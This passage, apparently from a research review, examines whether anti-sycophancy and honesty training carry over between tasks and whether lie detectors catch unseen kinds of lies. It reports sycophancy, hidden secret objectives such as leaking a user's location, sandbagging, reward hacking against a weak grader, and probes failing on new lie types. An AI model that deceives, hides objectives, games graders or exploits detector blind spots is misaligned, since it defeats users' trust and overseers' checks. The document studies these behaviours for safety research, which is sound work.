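$$\Delta(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

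A high score means that removing the weight is predicted to make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the billions that remained.

They tested the pruned models on new factual questions and on other forms of sycophancy, including social sycophancy, which means affirming users when there is no checkable answer. ELEPHANT, the self-image benchmark, measures how often a model validates the user, responds indirectly, or accepts the user's framing. The table's figures are percentages, and lower means less sycophantic.

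| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| New dataset, more natural wording | 56.5 | 38.6 | 54.7 | 33.6 |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User argues for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |
| Positive feedback on work | 49.4 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 47.9 |
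| ELEPHANT, open-ended questions | 93.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| ELEPHANT, advice | 92.0 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| Moral verdict reversed under pressure | 33.0 | 28.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |

Factual sycophancy fell by roughly a third or more in every condition shown, including under forms of pressure not used to choose the weights. Feedback and social sycophancy barely changed. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on factual sycophancy but moved Llama's feedback score by 5 points, so the small differences in the lower rows mean little.

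The flat feedback scores are more informative than the flat ELEPHANT scores because the feedback test can detect an improvement. A system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, cut Llama's rate of positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3%. The ELEPHANT averages stayed between 87% and 99% whatever Shapira and colleagues tried, so they may be too hard to shift.

Measuring whether training transfers requires fine-tuning a model on one form of sycophancy and testing it on another. Steering shows only whether two behaviours can change separately, pruning whether they depend on some of the same weights, and a system prompt what a model can already do when told to. Shapira and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Their results make it doubtful that factual training would reduce flattery, but don't rule it out.

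### Training on personal advice

Training directly on social sycophancy can produce large gains. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that models side with users partly because they neglect everyone else involved. In its method, PlurPO, a model reads about a conflict, lists the other people affected, and writes several candidate replies. A frozen copy of the model then judges whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each reply. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts over replies that someone vetoes.

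They used four datasets, each with 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 held-out prompts:

| Dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap from the human rate of endorsing the user's action | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts in which the crowd blamed the user | Model sides with the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
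| Conflicts told from both sides | Model clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on held-out prompts from the same dataset, so the table doesn't show whether a model trained on quarrels also stops endorsing harmful plans. The training signal also resembles the test. During training, the frozen model classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, and the simulated people vote on that classification. At test time, a different model classifies replies in a similar way.

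PlurPO's procedure did work beyond the data used to develop it. The researchers tuned its prompts and settings on general advice questions and then used them on all four datasets. Preference data that they built with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter one, but this is transfer between models, not between kinds of deference.

For advice and harmful plans, the endorsement rate counts only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the user's action, so a model could become evasive without changing its score. The two-sided conflicts are harder to pass by always answering the same way, because a model should give opposite verdicts to the two narrators. The researchers count clearing both narrators and blaming both as separate errors.

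### Rejecting correct users

A model trained to resist users may also resist them when they are right. Beigi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then gave the correct answer and added, "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on synthetic anti-sycophancy data accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections. The same base models accepted between 60.9% and 75.2% when the researchers only prompted them to think step by step. Models trained with SMART accepted between 64.8% and 79.6%, so training against sycophancy doesn't have to make a model reject so many correct answers.

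Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is stubborn because it is one case of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer in light of new information. To test this, they gave exam questions to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each question with a claim that a particular wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was mainly seeking the user's approval.

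They then compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, so switching would correct the mistake.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

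A test with only mistaken users would make Opus 5 look far better than Sonnet 5. The second column shows that Opus 5 is also much less likely to revise its answers on good authority. But these averages combine helpful and harmful revisions, so they don't show which model is better at telling good claims from bad ones.

Models may also differ in how strongly they hold their first answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked at changes within each model, using system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, for two models with downloadable weights, steering. Deference to the user and to credible sources fell together, even though the prompts never mentioned outside sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the other two.

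The pruned models showed the same side effect, although the researchers had chosen which weights to prune without any examples of outside sources. They measured how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported. In Llama, pruning reduced this shift by 53% for a correct claim from a reliable source and by 35% for a user's false claim. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, so pruning reduced sycophancy more than it reduced useful updating. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using reliable-source examples instead, 30% to 39% were the same as in the original set. A set chosen for factual recall shared only about 1%.

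This seems to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that steering can change false agreement while leaving true agreement almost untouched, probably because the two studies define good agreement differently. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments, the model already knows the answer, so it can agree with a true claim without learning anything from the user. In Shapira and colleagues' test of useful updating, the model starts out wrong and has to rely on someone else. Preserving agreement with known facts may be much easier than preserving openness to correction.

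### Becoming cold

Over-correction can also affect tone. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) argues that some tests reward it. ELEPHANT, for example, can count warranted warmth as a failure. The *FIGS* benchmark scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what users have shared without distorting it or overriding their choices. A simulated user talks with the model for ten turns and adapts to its replies. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target validation.

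The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. In every model, the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy, by 24 to 57 points, but increased validation failures. The increase was statistically significant for five models.

| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt |
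|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

The remaining sycophancy was almost all mild, but about half of the validation failures under the accuracy prompt were severe. Most of the damage came from replies that ignored or misrepresented what the user had said about their feelings or circumstances. A benchmark that scored only sycophancy would have shown a large improvement.

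However, Pulipaka and colleagues also included scenarios in which the user gives facts that justify a change of position, and their judge found no failure to update under either prompt. Shapira and colleagues' prompts made models less willing to follow an expert or textbook that gave an answer without reasons. Models that have become less responsive to authority may still respond to concrete evidence, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

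The conversations also exposed failures that a one-message test would miss. Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. The professor prompts test only the first reply, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model responds to a user who keeps insisting.

A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on the four models tested, while validation failures stayed at or below their original level. But the researchers had tuned this prompt by hand against their judge's rubric, so it may have succeeded partly because it fit that rubric. They released FIGS for evaluation only, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to fit the judge.

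## Does training for honesty carry over to other kinds of lying?

Honesty is harder to test than agreement with users, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. Some honesty training appears to carry over further than any of the sycophancy training did. In the best case, training on a few hundred short quiz conversations led a model to confess secret goals during long tasks. But in several later experiments, training on ordinary chat data or even wrong answers produced much of the same change, so part of an apparent gain in honesty can have another cause.

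In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues identify lies by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers without that pressure. They argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy instead.

### From quiz errors to secret goals

The strongest positive result comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects. Each question appears in two conversations. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when the user asks whether the answer was true, says yes. In the other, it answers wrongly and, when asked, admits the answer was false. The model trained on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give wrong answers half the time as well as to admit them.

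Li and colleagues tested the model on four tasks that were very unlike a quiz. Each ran for 20 to 150 turns, in which the model booked travel for conference visitors, planned a day trip or tutored a user. In the hidden condition, the system prompt also contained a secret objective and an instruction to keep it strictly confidential. The objective was to book only American Airlines flights despite the much higher cost, share the user's location indefinitely with an outside address, obtain the user's email address, or give the user a suspicious link. In the control condition, the model had only the ordinary task. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

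They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of confessions that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of hidden objectives that the model confesses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts confessions when there was a hidden objective, $FP$ counts confessions when there was none, and $FN$ counts denials when there was one. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed, so its F1 was 0. After training, its average F1 was 0.98.

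The control condition matters because a model could learn to confess to any accusation. With equal numbers of hidden and control transcripts, a model that always confessed would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of control cases, so it had not just learned to confess every time.

When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objectives, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In a harder version, the researchers gave the model an innocent second objective to offer as a cover story. On three of the four tasks, this didn't reduce the share of true details it revealed. Asking whether its behaviour had been harmful worked less well than asking directly about hidden objectives, partly because some of the behaviour, such as booking an overpriced flight,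 isn't obviously harmful.

On the ladder of distance, training and testing differed in topic, template, form of honesty and setting. A same-recipe test could have missed the effect because GPT-4.1 could already say correctly whether its previous quiz answer was true about 99% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. The denominator of the transfer ratio would have been close to zero.

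### Why the model had to learn to answer wrongly

Li and colleagues also changed parts of the training data to find out which of them the effect depended on.

| Training data | Confessions of hidden objectives |
|---|---|
| Model learns to give false answers and to admit them | Near-perfect detection |
| False answers already written, model learns only to admit them | Much weaker detection on two tasks, no details on any |
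| The same, plus an instruction to answer falsely where the answer is false | Partly restored |
| Hard questions, with admissions that match the model's belief | Largely restored |
| Hard questions, with admissions that match the true answer | Mostly gone |

The model in the second row still trains on hundreds of honest admissions, but it was already making such admissions correctly, so the training had little to change. When Li and colleagues instead trained a model only to give false answers, its accuracy at judging those answers fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. The full procedure therefore creates some dishonesty about quiz answers while also training against it.

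This suggests that honesty training transfers only if the data includes cases in which the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already gives Paris as the capital of France won't become more honest from training on a thousand more questions about capitals. If this holds generally, a large dataset of entirely honest responses can be useless for teaching honesty that transfers.

For the last two rows, the researchers used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. They kept the questions the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. One version of the training data had the model call its wrong answer true and the correct answer false, which is mistaken but honest. The other had it do the reverse. Only the mistaken but honest version led to much confession later. This is strong evidence that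 the honesty of the training data caused the later confessions, since the two versions differ only in whether the admissions match the model's belief.

The evidence from the second row is less clear because training on false answers also made the model less likely to follow system prompts. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's instruction, the original GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Confessing meant disobeying a system prompt, so a less obedient model would confess more even if it were no more honest. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the rise in confessions but was probably not the main cause. The 11-point drop looks small compared with that rise, from never confessing to nearly always confessing.

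The other limit is that the secret objective was in the prompt, so the model could confess by repeating it. When the trained model answered questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, detection fell only slightly. The experiment shows that training can make a model disclose what it has read. A model that picked up an objective during training might be unable to describe it, and Li and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such cases. The trained model also completed its secret objectives about as often as before.

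### Confession training at OpenAI

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI reported testing a related method on GPT-5-Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, a structured report on which instructions applied, how well it complied and what it was unsure about. Another language model grades the report for accuracy. The researchers added this step to ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested the model in different settings where models sometimes hack rewards or invent facts. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training and improved somewhat with it.

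Whether the model became more honest is disputed. The tests gave it an incentive to misbehave in its main answer, but little incentive to lie in the confession. OpenAI's researchers examined inaccurate confessions from before and after training and found none in which the model had deliberately left something out. The errors came from confusion or ambiguity. If there were no lies to correct, the condition suggested by Li and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that training made the model more honest. The model may instead have learned to write more thorough reports.

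Another possible explanation was that the model had learned the grader's preferences. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had used different graders in training and testing. The training grader had a general instruction to score the report's accuracy. Each test had its own grader, which checked whether the report admitted a particular misdeed, and the researchers counted only the cases in which the model had committed that misdeed. A critic at Anthropic accepted that this made simple overfitting to the training grader unlikely, but still thought thoroughness was a more likely explanation than honesty.

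Different graders can still share a weakness. The training grader seemed to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer confession contains more sentences that a test grader could count as an admission. If length raised the test scores in this way, the model should also have confessed more often to things it had not done, and on some tests it did, slightly.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from a task in which the model had to write lines with a set number of words. During training, the model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number, while the share of wrong answers it admitted in its confessions rose towards 100%. No one planted this deception, so it is closer to the kind developers worry about. But the researchers did not run the same training without confessions, which would help show whether confession training caused the rise. They expect that confession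 accuracy would have stayed flat in such a run. The critic expected it to rise anyway, because in some unpublished experiments models that learned to hack also became better at recognising hacks.

### Models trained to lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested lies that Li and colleagues' experiment did not cover. In November 2025 they compared ways of making 32 "model organisms", models deliberately made dishonest for study, tell the truth. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the most effective method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate across five kinds of test from 27% to 52%. In three of the five, the models had been trained to lie.

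Some accounts give a higher figure of 65% but differ on its source. *AI Safety at the Frontier* attributes it to fine-tuning combined with prompts that encourage honesty, while another summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, attributes it to fine-tuning alone. The safer figure for the effect of training is 52%, which means the models are still dishonest about half the time.

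Anthropic also found that one file of honesty data it had released consisted entirely of dishonest responses, so anyone who trained a model on it would have taught the model to be dishonest. Anthropic has replaced the file and believes its own experiments used the correct data.

A more basic problem with tests on models trained to lie is that a model that says something false may not know the truth. It may have come to believe the falsehood, or it may be repeating it by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that existing model organisms often don't hold beliefs that contradict what they say. It surveyed seven families of these models and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. Their creators had usually checked that the models showed the intended behaviour, but not that they believed otherwise.

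The hidden behaviour can also disappear during honesty training. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey secret instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and to deny having done so. An instruction might be to reply in Polish. On 176 new prompts with a secret instruction, the model followed the instruction 81% of the time and confessed 0.6% of the time.

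The researchers then applied Li and colleagues' self-report training. Confessions rose to 58.5%, but most of them were false. The model now followed the secret instruction on only 8% of the prompts. It confessed 103 times and followed the instruction 14 times, so at least 89 of the confessions were to something it hadn't done. It also confessed on 27.7% of the 224 prompts that contained no secret instruction.

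This model's F1 score is about 0.60, while a model that confessed on every prompt would score 0.61. The trained model confessed about twice as often when a secret instruction was present, so its confessions weren't random, but they were far less reliable than in Li and colleagues' experiment. Some were also in the wrong format for the question. When asked whether it was following a side objective, the model might reply that its last answer was not the truth, much as it would have about a quiz answer.

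Training on Wang and colleagues' honesty data had a similar effect. The model followed 13% of the secret instructions and confessed on 52% of the prompts that had none. Basani and colleagues then tried Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers unrelated to honesty. Training on only 500 of its examples cut the share of secret instructions the model followed from 82% to about 8%, so almost any further training seems to erase this behaviour.

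A simpler behaviour, never writing the word "smile", was just as fragile in another model. After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, that model used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. The researchers also tested a model that had learned to flatter users from machine-written articles or stories, a method called synthetic document training. It flattered users in 22 of 25 replies before self-report training and in none afterwards.

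Wang and colleagues used the same kind of secret-instruction model in one of their tests and did not report how often it still obeyed after honesty training. Part of their gain may therefore come from the model losing the trained behaviour. This doesn't explain the results of the tests in which a prompt created the pressure to lie. It also doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result, because they checked that their model still completed its secret objectives.

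Training may still reveal objectives a model learned earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic described introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and found that they work on models fine-tuned in very different ways. As with the secret instructions, a correct confession is most informative if the model still has the behaviour.

### Models trained to censor

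Researchers can study models that developers have trained to give false answers for their own reasons, rather than train models to lie for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often refuse, deflect or give false answers when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of the correct information.

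The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They tuned their methods on 10 of these and tested them on the other 90. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. Another model judged whether each response mentioned a fact, contradicted it or left it out. Omissions matter because a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as Anthropic points out in work on lie detectors.

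For fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues adapted two kinds of data from Wang and colleagues. In one, the system prompt encourages deception but the assistant answers honestly. In the other, the assistant admits that it has deceived the user. Training on this data worked especially well for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which revealed 73% of the facts across ten attempts at each question, up from 26% before the training. The data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must have already known these facts.

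But training on Alpaca also made the answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training may undo the censorship, or that practice in following instructions may promote honesty. Honesty data worked better than Alpaca, so some of the gain may depend on the content of the honesty data. However, in a comment on Basani and colleagues' post, a researcher who had worked with Chinese models called the two kinds of data similarly effective.

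The source of the answers also mattered. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, honesty scores fell. This is hard to explain if any further training weakens censorship. DeepSeek censors the same topics, and its answers to ordinary questions may have passed this tendency on, but the researchers did not establish this.

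Putting examples in the prompt had a similar effect to fine-tuning. The models became much more truthful after seeing 16 of their own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, but unrelated chat examples also helped noticeably. The researchers think filling the prompt with earlier conversation may be enough to weaken the censorship.

Whether a model has become more honest or merely worse at censoring doesn't matter to someone who wants the facts, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants honesty as a general trait. A model that no longer evades questions about Tiananmen may be no less likely to hide a failed test from its user. No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers.

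### The same training with false answers

Honesty data differs from Alpaca in many ways, including the questions and the length and style of the answers. A closer comparison keeps the task the same and changes only whether the answers are true. An experiment in July 2026 made this kind of comparison to test whether training on falsehoods makes a model generally dishonest.

The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts from a collection that records each author's gender. They told it to reason from evidence in the text and commit to an answer, male or female. It chose wrongly 29% of the time. From the model's own responses, they built true and false training sets in two ways:

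| Training set | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| True, filtered | From responses that were right | Right |
| False, filtered | From responses that were wrong | Wrong |
| True, overwritten | From responses that were right | Right |
| False, overwritten | From the same responses | Switched to the wrong gender |

The two methods have different weaknesses. Filtering keeps the reasoning natural, but the posts the model got wrong may differ from those it got right. Switching the answer avoids this problem but leaves a conclusion that contradicts the argument before it. If both methods give the same result, neither weakness is likely to explain it.

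The tests were far removed from guessing an author's gender. They included Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions on censored topics, which a Claude model scored for Chinese government framing, deflection, coverage of the facts and acknowledgement of the historical record. The other tests were:

- FalseQA, which asks questions with a false premise
- TruthfulQA
- BBQ, a test of social bias
- a sycophancy test
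- MASK
- Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test a model in simulated situations

On the censored topics, all four training sets reduced government framing by about 14 points. True and false answers had the same effect on framing and deflection. The researchers found the same pattern in another model, Gemma 3 27B, and across their tests true and false training usually had nearly identical effects. Because false answers produced the same improvement, practice in careful, truthful reasoning about blog authors can't explain why the model became more candid about Chinese history. The cause must be something the training sets shared, such as the task, the format or the additional training itself. If the researchers had used only true answers, they could have reported that truthful reasoning caused the improvement.

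This comparison doesn't show that a model treats true and false answers alike in every kind of training. Many of the wrong answers may have been honest mistakes, and training on those may teach a model to make errors but not to deceive.

The researchers therefore looked for answers that contradicted information the model had. They sampled 16 responses for each post and kept those that were persuasive but wrong. To check whether the model had information about the correct gender, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. For the 34 responses they kept, the probe identified the right gender 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on these responses was the only kind of training that increased government framing, but the effect was weak, and the MASK score did not change. With only 34 responses, of which perhaps a quarter or more didn't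 contradict information the model had, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Two other training methods, one of them based on reinforcement learning, also had little effect on honesty elsewhere. The same was true of training on answers that revealed or hid something the model had inferred about the user, such as that the user was a teenager. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

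These results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who also compared versions of the same training data but found that it mattered a great deal whether admissions matched the model's belief. One possible reason is that their training task was more like their test. Their model was trained to report on its own earlier answer and tested on confessing a secret objective, while the model here was trained to guess about a blogger and tested on questions about Chinese history. Li and colleagues were also trying to make a model more honest, whereas this experiment tried to make one less honest, so its failure to spread dishonesty doesn't show that honesty can't spread.

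A more direct test would train one model with Wang and colleagues' honesty training and another with a matched version that uses dishonest responses, then test both on MASK and on tasks with hidden objectives. If both models confessed more, honesty could not be the explanation. If only the model trained on honest responses did, the case for transfer would be much stronger, provided that the models still had something to confess.

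## Do lie detectors recognise kinds of lies they were not trained on?

When a model scores better after honesty training, it can be hard to tell what has changed. A lie detector has a simpler job: it reads a transcript, or a model's internal activity, and scores how likely an answer is to be a lie. Researchers can train a detector on each type of lie and test it on every other type, which gives a complete table of transfers between recipes. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of a detector trained on type $i$ and tested on type $j$, and let $B_j$ be the AUROC on type $j$ before training. The transfer ratio for the pair is

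$$\frac{A_{ij} - B_j}{A_{ii} - B_i}.$$

In most experiments so far, detectors have done very well on the types of lie they were trained on and much worse on others. A detector that calls everything a lie has an AUROC of 0.5, so a detector can't raise its score just by favouring one answer.

### Training on half the types

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) devised 12 ways to make models lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one setup, a model plays chess and is told it will be permanently shut down if its rating exceeds 1200. In another, it speaks for a company that recalled a drug over possible contamination, but its manager wants to emphasise a packaging defect. A third uses examples to teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and defends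 it without mentioning the star.

As in MASK, the researchers compared answers given with and without pressure, then used GPT-5 to check which contradictions were lies. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

Fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types. If both groups started at 0.60, the transfer ratio (the gain on new types divided by the gain on trained types) is 0.29 to 0.43. The true ratio is probably lower, because the fine-tuned detector barely beat the untrained model on the new types, which suggests that their baseline was above 0.60. With a baseline of 0.68, for example, the ratio would be 0.06 to 0.20.

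Adding more types of lies to the training data didn't close the gap, and neither did longer training. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples. Asking a larger model to spot lies often worked better than fine-tuning a smaller one. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own transcripts with no extra training, although its lies may have been easier to spot.

### What carried over between types

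Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging (hiding an ability or deliberately doing badly). One of the better transfers came from training detectors on models that denied having an ability and testing them on models that played chess below their strength.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. For instance, a detector trained on sycophancy could learn to spot agreement, and one trained on sandbagging could learn to spot claims of inability. The chess result is weak evidence for this, since both settings involve sandbagging and a detector that recognised sandbagging in general would also have transferred. Stronger evidence is that detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play, although both sets of scenarios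 came from the MASK benchmark.

Evidence from inside a model also supports the surface explanation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the features a probe weighted most heavily seemed to be specific to its training data. They had a language model pick features that looked more relevant to deception in general, and trained new probes on those alone. On an insider trading task, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained directly on the test lies, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. The training data therefore contained a more general signal that ordinary training had underused.

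For some of the lies, a detector may have had little else to learn. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. In the star example, the process that writes the explanation may lack the information that the star decided the answer, so the model would be making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. In line with this, untrained models did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves.

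Other answers may not have been meant to mislead. A model with little confidence might switch to the user's answer, and a detector trained on such cases would learn only to recognise agreement. In role-play, a model may hold different beliefs as a company representative than it does otherwise, in which case the detector would learn to spot a change of context.

The labels were also unreliable. When GPT-5 checked them, it changed about 25% overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier messages. Random errors can't explain the whole gap between trained and untrained types, because they would also have lowered the score on trained types, which reached 0.95. Consistent errors could explain more of it. If the labels in one setting mostly track agreement, a detector can fit them almost perfectly and learn nothing that helps in other settings.

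### The same pattern in other collections

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure transfer between datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. With chance as the baseline, the transfer ratio is 0.48. In 6 of the 30 train-test pairings, the probe did worse than chance, so it tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

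Mixing did help in this case. Probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Hopkins and colleagues got a different result, which could be due to either of two differences between the studies: the lies they used and the kinds of detector.

On the hardest dataset in Liars' Bench, a detector can appear to work by learning a shortcut. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it does know it. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, whereas most honest answers claim knowledge. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from role-played characters who pretend not to know things. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. When they compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," it scored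 0.712, which random directions in the model's activity can also reach.

A good AUROC on this dataset also doesn't guarantee a usable detector. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. But their AUROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its own answer to a science question with one endorsed by a user with a PhD.

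Chat training seems to have widened this divide. Probes trained on factual and similar statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama 70B without chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. A detector that works on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after further training.

To explain which transfers worked, Ying and colleagues compared the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ of probes trained on two types. They used a measure of similarity that gives more importance to directions in which the test data vary:

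$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's activity on the test data. This similarity predicted transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). But computing $w_B$ requires labelled lies of the second type, so a developer can't use the formula to predict performance on a type of lie without first collecting examples of it.

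A single probe trained on all the types did well on every one, which shows that the types share some signal. But the test included only types that were also in the training data, so it gives little evidence of whether the probe would detect a new one. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

The layout of a conversation can also affect how well lie detectors work. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that they transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. A change of language may matter less. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly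 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Translation changes the words but not necessarily the kind of lie, so this test differs from Hopkins and colleagues'.

### Lies with verified beliefs

All of these results depend on correct labels, which in turn depend on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 model organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One treats the user as a woman. When translating a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings, but when asked the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and then says it doesn't. They discarded transcripts in which the reasoning showed no sign of the belief. They also checked that the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, where the gender models assumed the trained gender 60% to 78% of the time.

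They compared these trained lies with lies induced by prompts. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies with varied motives | Prompted to hide the user's gender | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
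| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first and last detectors fail on the gender lie even when a prompt produces it (middle column), so training can't be the only reason they fail on the organisms. The "did you lie?" probe handles the prompted version well, so its drop on the organisms more likely comes from the training.

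Part of the drop comes from the choice of threshold. The facts probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, still well above chance, but the threshold that worked for ordinary answers no longer separated lies from honest replies.

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The comparison favours it because the test included only transcripts whose reasoning revealed what the organism believed. Verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test built this way leaves out lies that nobody can yet verify.

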